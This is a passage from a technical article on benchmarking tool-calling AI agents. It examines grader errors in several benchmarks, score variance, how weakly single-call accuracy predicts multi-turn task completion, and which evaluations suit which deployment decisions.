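| Benchmark | How it grades | Tested model | Runs | Disagreements | Rate |
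|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database and required statements | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge checks claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL V4 | Calls and simulated data | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The benchmarks with the lowest and second-highest rates both grade with fixed rules, so replacing an LLM judge with a program does not by itself make the grades reliable.

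For τ²-bench, eight of the 11 disagreements were false negatives and three were false positives. In one false negative, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The remaining two reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state, but the grader failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that includes the flights the customer had asked to cancel.

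In one of the false positives, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without making a return, and the run passed. The experts judged the task unfinished. But a run that leaves the database unchanged can pass only if the reference contains no return either, so whether the experts were right depends on whether the shop's rules allowed these returns, which Vaghasiya and colleagues do not discuss.

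The audit tested only one model per benchmark. Another model might trigger the grader's faults more or less often, so the rates aren't a reliable way to rank the four benchmarks. They also don't show whether better grading would change the models' ranking. A grader that is wrong about 20% of runs can still rank models correctly if its errors affect all of them equally.

It is also unclear how the runs were selected. The methods section describes a review of "each flagged instance", while the results say that experts reviewed all 496 runs. If the experts had read only suspicious runs, 18.5% would overstate the error rate. They seem to have read nearly complete sets, since LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks per run, BFCL's base variant has 200, and τ²-bench retail has 114. The choice of 89 runs for MCP-Atlas is unexplained.

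The false negative about flights is labeled "τ²-Bench Retail", although flights belong to the airline domain, so either some of the 112 runs are airline runs or the example comes from outside the audited set. The experts settled their differences before assigning a final label, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed at first. Vaghasiya and colleagues also use the audit to argue for their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gives them an interest in finding faults in the others. The individual errors are still real, but the 18.5% is only a rough estimate.

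### Disputed failures in BFCL's multi-turn tasks

The audit examined 50 of the BFCL runs more closely. The official grader failed 25 of them, 20 because the simulated data didn't match the target and five because the model wrote nothing in a turn. Some of the 20 were real failures, such as a missing action. In others, the data differed from the target by a punctuation mark or in a field unrelated to the request.

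*Forethought* contains more detailed examples. Its main subject is a system that breaks a request into steps and checks each one before a language model acts on it, and three of its four authors also worked on the audit. Bhat and colleagues reviewed failed runs by hand and divided the grader's errors into three groups:

- **Setup that the reference leaves out.** A user wants to fly from Los Angeles to New York. The reference already contains the airport codes LAX and JFK, while the agent looks them up and logs in before booking.
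- **Extra calls with no effect on the result.** An agent checks whether it is logged in before it posts a tweet.
- **Another way to the same result.** Asked to find a support ticket, an agent lists all of the user's tickets instead of requesting ticket 1.

The ticket example is convincing, because the list contains everything the user asked for. The other two are more doubtful. In the flight example, the user had already supplied an access token, so the extra login was probably unnecessary, and it may have changed the simulated account. In the tweet example, the extra read-only call should not matter, because BFCL's documented rules ignore such calls. Something else, perhaps the wording of the tweet, must have caused the failure.

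In another example, the agent moves into a folder and then searches it, whereas the reference searches it from outside. Both find the same files, but the agent is now in a different folder, which could make a later command in the same conversation go wrong. Bhat and colleagues intended to keep counting unrequested changes as real errors, but it is hard to decide whether this change should count as one.

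The manual corrections raised every score, but not equally. On BFCL V4, they added an average of 11 points to the five base models tested alone and 20 points to the same models inside Forethought. Claude Haiku 4.5 with Forethought rose from 73.0% to 91.5% and overtook Claude Opus 4.7 alone, which rose from 77.0% to 85.5%.

A strict grader may penalize Forethought more because it makes more preparatory calls. But Bhat and colleagues do not claim that the reviewers were independent of the system's development, and nobody else has checked the corrected grades. The reviewers also read only failed runs, so they could change failures to passes but could not catch runs that had wrongly passed. For these reasons, Bhat and colleagues treat the automatic scores as their main results.

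Opus 4.7 scored 77.0% on the base multi-turn tasks of BFCL V4 but 42.0% on those of BFCL V3, although V4 kept V3's multi-turn tasks. The paper does not explain the gap, which is far larger than the effect of the manual corrections on Opus's score. The two scores must come from different settings or different versions of the grader.

### The same test, 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the same model on LiveMCPBench 23 times without changing the setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

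Part of this variation comes from the grader. For each task, a language model lists the key points that a good answer should cover, then judges the run against that list. It writes a new list for every run, so the same behaviour can be judged more strictly in one run than in the next. The software's default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is weaker than the judge the LiveMCPBench paper recommends.

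The 18.9-point range reflects the instability of the whole test, not of the judge alone, because every repetition ran the agent again and the agent's behaviour also varied. Measuring the judge's share would require grading one fixed set of runs many times, which Vaghasiya and colleagues did not do.

If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success in every run, independently of the others, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which should make the standard deviation smaller. The measured standard deviation is slightly larger, at 5.4 points, so something may have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool that was temporarily unavailable. With only 23 runs, the excess could also be due to chance.

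The range between the best and worst scores grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for comparing models. Single runs of two equally good agents would differ by more than 15 points about one time in 20. If each score were the average of five runs, that threshold would fall to about 7 points. Many published comparisons depend on smaller differences between single runs.

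### Repairing the graders

One remedy is to check only the data that matters to the request. τ-Bench Verified partly does this by accepting several outcomes where the policy leaves a choice, such as a new booking with either no checked bags or three free ones. But narrower checks can miss damage elsewhere, such as an extra refund on O-881. A safer design ignores harmless differences, such as punctuation in a note, but still checks for collateral changes, as AppWorld does.

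Another remedy is to have a program check the final data before a language model judges anything else. Tool-Veritas, the benchmark proposed by Vaghasiya and colleagues, gives each task a list of conditions that this data must meet. For the refund, one condition could be that the shop has refunded $18.00 on O-917. The task fails if any condition isn't met. An LLM judge then assesses qualities that are hard to express as conditions, such as the clarity of the confirmation message, but it can't turn a failure into a pass.

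Tool-Veritas also gives the agent a limited chance to correct a rejected call, and records success at the first attempt separately from success after a repair. An ordinary pass rate loses this distinction, as it does in the contact example.

In a test with six models and 70 tasks, experts agreed with Tool-Veritas on 401 of 420 verdicts, or 95.5%. All 19 disagreements were false negatives. However, the experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence of Tool-Veritas's accuracy, because experts passed only 41 of its 70 runs and agreed with Tool-Veritas on 66. The tasks and most of the models differ from those in the audit, so the 95.5% does not show that Tool-Veritas would grade τ²-bench or BFCL runs more accurately than their own graders do.

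Benchmark maintainers have also repaired or removed faulty tasks. Many of the corrections that Barres and colleagues adopted for τ³-bench came from outside audits, especially one at Amazon, and from other contributors, including Anthropic. τ-bench scores from before and after these corrections are therefore not directly comparable.

On its *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, Princeton's AI agent leaderboard HAL takes the simpler approach of leaving out the 24 tasks with known faults and recalculating every score on the rest. HAL uses this version in its main results. It removes the known errors but leaves only 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points.

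## How well single-call scores predict task completion

Models that score well on single calls usually score much lower on longer tasks. In LLM Reference's copy of the BFCL V4 table of 12 April 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning scores 88.27% on the curated single-call questions, 78.46% on the user-contributed ones and 58.87% on the multi-turn tasks. Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail, and grader errors may account for some of the gap.

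Even when single-call scores are much higher than task-completion scores, they can still help in choosing a model, provided both rank the models in the same order. For example, if every model lost 29 points on longer tasks, the same model would still rank first.

### Two rankings on one leaderboard

LLM Reference gives the separate columns for 12 entries, none of them among the strongest models at the end of 2026. In every row, the columns add up to the published overall score when weighted as BFCL specifies, so copying errors are unlikely.

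| Model | Curated single calls | User-contributed single calls | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 87.56% | 80.90% | 68.00% |
| o3 | 81.94% | 73.21% | 62.25% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.27% | 78.46% | 58.87% |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 81.58% | 79.42% | 51.12% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.60% | 78.68% | 50.63% |
| Command A Reasoning | 86.27% | 78.61% | 50.12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.77% | 82.01% | 47.87% |
| Grok 4 | 82.75% | 72.54% | 47.00% |
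| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 85.52% | 76.02% | 44.88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.33% | 78.68% | 44.62% |
| GPT-5 nano | 68.00% | 59.44% | 34.50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.85% | 70.39% | 28.12% |

Grok 4.1 Fast scores 29 points lower on multi-turn tasks than on curated calls, but it ranks third on both. Qwen3-235B falls from first on curated calls to tenth on multi-turn tasks.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is

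ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For curated calls and multi-turn tasks, the squared differences add up to 246, which gives ρ = 0.14. For user-contributed calls and multi-turn tasks, ρ is 0.51.

Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.7. Both correlations also depend on a doubtful score, GPT-5.2's on multi-turn tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 48.5% and LLM Reference as 28.12%, although the two sources agree on the model's scores for single calls, web search and memory. With the higher score, the correlations fall to 0.02 and 0.37.

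The way the sample was selected also lowers the correlation. All 12 entries come from the top 29 of the leaderboard, which ranks models by an overall score that includes both kinds of test. A model with a poor multi-turn score needs good scores elsewhere to rank that high, so the sample over-represents models with uneven results.

### Scores crowded near the ceiling

All the models in the table except GPT-5 nano score between 81% and 91% on curated calls, but their multi-turn scores range from 28% to 68%. Five of them (o3, Grok 4, Kimi K2, GPT-5.2 and Nanbeige4-3B) are within 1.2 points of each other on curated calls, so close that the checker's errors could easily explain their order. Their multi-turn scores differ by up to 34 points.

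A narrow range weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. Suppose that two scores have an ordinary linear correlation of r across all models, and that a selected group has only a fraction u of the original spread on the first score. The expected correlation within the group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose single-call scores correlate with task completion at r = 0.8 across all models, and the standard deviation of those scores among strong models is 0.3 times the standard deviation across all models (u = 0.3). The standard range-restriction formula then gives a correlation among the strong models (r′) of only 0.37. A single-call test could therefore separate weak models from strong ones and still be little help in choosing among the strong ones.

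A study with many more models fits this explanation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the results of 109 models on 1,000 BFCL items. A single pattern accounted for 81% of the variation in which models passed which items. The measure of effective dimensions was 1.5, where 1 would mean that all items rank the models the same way. General ability therefore explains most of the variation in results across a wide range of models.

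But when Sha and Zhao grouped BFCL's 20 categories by how similarly the models ranked in them, simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript formed one group and the multi-turn categories another. The second pattern accounted for only 5% of the variation among items but 26% of the variation among category averages. The first pattern's share also depends on the mix of items, so a sample made up mostly of single calls would make BFCL look more uniform.

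### The same model through two interfaces

Single-call scores can also change with the interface, even when the multi-turn score does not. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) quotes official BFCL results for two of the models above using built-in function calling. LLM Reference's figures come from runs where the same models received the schemas as ordinary text. The single-call column below averages the curated and user-contributed scores.

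| Model | Interface | Single calls | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Built-in function calling | 53.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Schemas in the prompt | 84.5% | 44.6% |
| Grok 4 | Built-in function calling | 80.5% | 33.9% |
| Grok 4 | Schemas in the prompt | 77.6% | 47.0% |

Changing the interface shifted Qwen3-235B's single-call score by 31 points but barely affected its multi-turn score. Grok 4 scored higher on single calls with one interface and higher on multi-turn tasks with the other. The results may come from different versions of the table, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

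Liu and colleagues quote official results for eight models, and the rank correlation between single-call and multi-turn scores is exactly zero. The most extreme case is Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which scored 83.9% on single calls and 2.1% on multi-turn tasks. A score that low suggests a mismatch between the model and the multi-turn harness. Nova 2 Lite's predecessor, Nova 1 Lite, completed 60% of the multi-turn agent tasks in another benchmark, ACEBench.

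### From BFCL to τ²-bench

Comparison with a separate benchmark avoids some of these problems, because a fault in BFCL's multi-turn grader can't affect τ²-bench scores. Dong and colleagues report scores on both benchmarks for several large models and for 12 small systems, nearly all based on Qwen3-8B. NoisyAgent-8B and Agent-Reflex-8B are trained versions of Qwen3-8B.

| Model | BFCL curated single calls | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench |
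|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 60.8% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 61.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 48.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.4% | 45.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 35.4% | 26.2% |
| NoisyAgent-8B | 65.4% | 34.8% | 42.8% |
| Agent-Reflex-8B | 88.8% | 47.1% | 62.1% |

On curated calls, the small Qwen3-8B is level with Gemini 3 Pro and eight points ahead of GPT-5.2, but it completes about a third as many tasks as either on τ²-bench. BFCL's multi-turn score ranks the first five models in the same order as τ²-bench, except that Gemini and Claude swap places.

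The 12 small systems show the same contrast. The rank correlation with τ²-bench is −0.03 for curated single calls and 0.61 for BFCL's multi-turn tasks. The sample is small and the systems are closely related, so the true value behind the 0.61 could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to almost 0.9. Still, the curated scores did not help predict how these systems ranked on τ²-bench.

### Whether training gains carry over

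Agent-Reflex-8B was trained from Qwen3-8B, so comparing the two models' results shows what the training changed. Dong and colleagues built 557 simulated environments based on popular MCP servers and replaced some tool results with realistic errors. They compared successful and failed runs, extracted rules for recovering from mistakes, and trained the model on runs that applied these rules. They then used reinforcement learning, with a program rewarding the model for completing tasks.

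The τ²-bench score rose from 26.2% to 62.1%, while the curated single-call score fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. NoisyAgent-8B, which was also trained with faulty tool results, gained 17 points on τ²-bench and lost 25 points on curated single calls. A developer who tracked only single-call accuracy would have seen a decline with both methods.

In logs from nine benchmarks, about one tool result in seven was an error (24,510 of 177,700). A single-call test ends before the model receives any result, so it can't measure how well the model handles results, including errors.

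Training on longer conversations does not always improve multi-turn scores. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on about 700 examples each, one with only single-turn examples and the other with only multi-turn ones. The original model scored 22.7% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Single-turn training lowered this to 20.2%, and multi-turn training lowered it to 15.9%. All three versions scored between 88% and 90% on curated single calls. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned mistakes in the multi-turn examples. They trained each copy only once, so the smaller drop may be due to chance.

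Adding a few instructions to the prompt had a much larger effect than this training. It raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score from 22.7% to 37.2%, but its single-call score only from 83.9% to 84.8%. Reinforcement learning on better multi-turn data then added two points to the multi-turn score and none to the single-call score.

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained four models by letting them act on 20 MCP servers with 343 tools. Each server kept its own data, so a transfer changed an account balance and an order used up stock. A program rewarded valid calls, correct arguments and the completion of required steps in order, and penalised unnecessary calls. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate successful conversations from the same data. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points. T-Eval tests individual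 tool-use skills.

| Model | Training | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | +10.2 | +3.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | +7.4 | −5.4 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement | +0.9 | +3.5 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | −3.6 | −14.3 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | +3.7 | +6.8 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation | +9.4 | +0.2 | +5.3 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Reinforcement | +0.1 | +6.4 | +4.4 |
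| Granite-4.1-8B | Imitation | −4.4 | −5.3 | +1.7 |

Reinforcement learning on executed tasks improved every score, although Granite's gain on BFCL was negligible. Imitation was much less reliable. It raised Qwen3-4B's BFCL score by 7.4 points but lowered its τ²-bench score by 5.4, so even a gain on one executed benchmark may not carry over to another. Some of the training servers, such as the file system and the travel service, overlap in subject with BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which may have contributed to the gains on BFCL.

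The exact gains are uncertain. When Abdelaziz and colleagues used a different language model to generate the training conversations, Qwen3-4B's gain on BFCL fell from 10.2 points to 3.8. They consider the difference between the two results to be within noise, and by that standard most of the other gains on BFCL are too.

### T-Eval's six skills

T-Eval, published in 2023, falls between a single-call test and a complete run. It divides tool use into six skills and scores each one separately. Questions that depend on earlier steps come with a correct history, as in a teacher-forced test. The refund task would provide questions like these:

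| Skill | Question in the refund task |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | Can the model write a call in the required format when it knows the tool and the values? |
| Planning | Can it list the three calls in a workable order? |
| Reasoning | After finding Ana's record, does it work out that it needs her orders? |
| Retrieval | Does it choose `list_orders` for that step? |
| Understanding | Does it fill in the customer ID correctly? |
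| Review | Can it tell whether a tool's reply means success or an error? |

Separate scores for different skills help explain why a model can write good calls and still fail to finish tasks. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 98.8 out of 100 on instruction following but only 64.7 on planning and 64.2 on reasoning, and it completed 25.8% of the τ²-bench tasks. Most single-call tests depend heavily on writing the call correctly, which this model already did almost perfectly.

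T-Eval and τ²-bench ranked the four original models in the same order. However, three of the models scored within one point of each other on τ²-bench, so the matching order mainly shows that both tests identified the weakest model. The rankings no longer matched after imitation training, when Qwen3-8B had the highest T-Eval score of the four and the lowest τ²-bench score. Unlike T-Eval, τ²-bench also tests how a model handles its own mistakes.

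### What single-call tests do well

Single-call tests need few resources because the model writes one response and a program checks it. They are also safe, since a wrong call never reaches a real customer or bank account, and more repeatable than longer tests. When Liu and colleagues ran BFCL with ten random seeds for each of five models, the single-call scores were largely stable, while the multi-turn scores varied by up to about three points.

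Another advantage is that a single-call test can show which part of a call went wrong. Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, tested five models with fewer than two billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Each of the 100 prompts named the tool and gave every value, so the model only had to put them into a JSON object. With two ways of generating text, this produced 1,000 responses, of which 658 failed:

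| First failure found | Responses |
|---|---|
| No readable JSON object | 588 |
| Wrong tool | 27 |
| Missing arguments | 40 |
| Wrong value | 3 |

Nearly 90% of the failures were formatting problems. At the most predictable decoding setting, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 75 readable calls, all correct. Twenty of its 25 failures came from the 20 weather prompts. Constraining the output format or adjusting the prompt would be the obvious first step, since either costs far less than training a better model.

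The program recorded only the first failure, so some unreadable responses may also have contained wrong values. Shahriar and Mastoi did not use the models' own chat formats, which probably lowered their scores. The best score, 79%, came from a test that required no choice of tool, and it is weak evidence of whether a model could handle Ana's refund.

Developers also use single-call tests to compare ways of presenting tools. *TSCG* (2026) used BFCL's schemas to test a compressed format for tool descriptions. Accuracy was 93.2% with the compressed schemas and 85.7% with the ordinary ones.

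*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) compares calls written in JSON with calls written as short Python programs on 309 single-turn BFCL questions. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with Python. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, although many of the other differences were within the margin of error. GPT-4o's score fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, mainly because it wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which stopped the program. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini had the same problem.

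Patel and colleagues also found a limit on parallel calls, the kind of limit a developer can find without running any real tools. When a task needed up to 70 JSON calls, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all of them. With 72 calls, it wrote the complete set in only 75% of cases, and with 100 it never did. When it wrote the calls in Python, it succeeded even with 100.

The tools in this experiment only returned their own arguments. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The tool didn't return the circumference, so the model calculated it in its own code. A model can't calculate a value it has to look up, such as Ana's order number. Patel and colleagues state that they measured how accurately models write arguments, and that the results may not apply when later calls depend on returned values.

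Tests whose questions need only a few calls can miss the advantage of letting a model write programs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% on the BFCL questions whether it used JSON or Python, but its average score on E-Bench was about 12 points higher when it could write programs.

### Which score for which decision

Single-call scores are a poor basis for ranking agents. Strong models' scores are too close together, the interface can change a score by 30 points, and an agent can get much better at completing tasks without any change in its single-call accuracy. The scores are much more useful for decisions about the calls themselves.

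| Decision | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Has an update broken the call format or the parser? | Single-call accuracy, with failures sorted by type |
| Which schema wording or call format is better? | Single-call accuracy on the same questions, followed by executed runs if real tasks need many calls |
| Has training improved the agent? | Executed runs on more than one benchmark, with single-call scores to check for new formatting errors |
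| Which model should handle refunds? | Repeated executed runs on tasks like the shop's own |
| Can the agent issue refunds without approval? | Executed runs that also check for broken rules and unwanted changes |

Executed runs cost more, so a developer can reasonably use single-call tests to shorten a list of candidates if someone looks at the failures before rejecting a model. With built-in function calling, Qwen3-235B scored only 37.4% on curated calls and would fail almost any threshold, but it completed more than twice as many τ²-bench tasks as Qwen3-8B, which scored 90.2% on the curated calls.
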